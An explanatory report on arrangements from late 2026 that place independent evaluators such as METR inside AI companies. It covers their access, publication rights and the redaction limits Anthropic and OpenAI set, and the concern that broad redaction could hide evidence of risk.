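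In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the private negotiations, both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One reported reason was fear that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

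On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. If METR thinks a cut is unjustified, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

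Anthropic gives its other evaluators fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, with METR alone at the highest. Evaluators on the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. A new evaluator with an unwelcome finding is therefore in a much weaker position than METR.

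Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't choose or dismiss them, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law obliges it to keep METR on. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House accord promising to work with independent evaluators, but the 2023 promises show how much discretion such a pledge can leave to the companies.

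These arrangements give the public conclusions but keep most of the underlying facts private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Readers could learn from a favourable METR report that a risk is low without getting any of the upstream information that the transparency index covers. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns of a wider shift toward private disclosure in both voluntary commitments and new laws.

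For safety practices and incidents, though, evaluators can add a judgement the company didn't write, which company documents rarely contain. METR's right to object to redactions also makes it riskier for Anthropic to remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing.

OpenAI has promised to bring evaluators inside as well. It told Reuters that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. "Confidential information" sounds broader than the list Anthropic agreed with METR. Some contracts between AI companies and evaluators can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Companies with a broad right to redact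 could therefore remove evidence of danger along with trade secrets.
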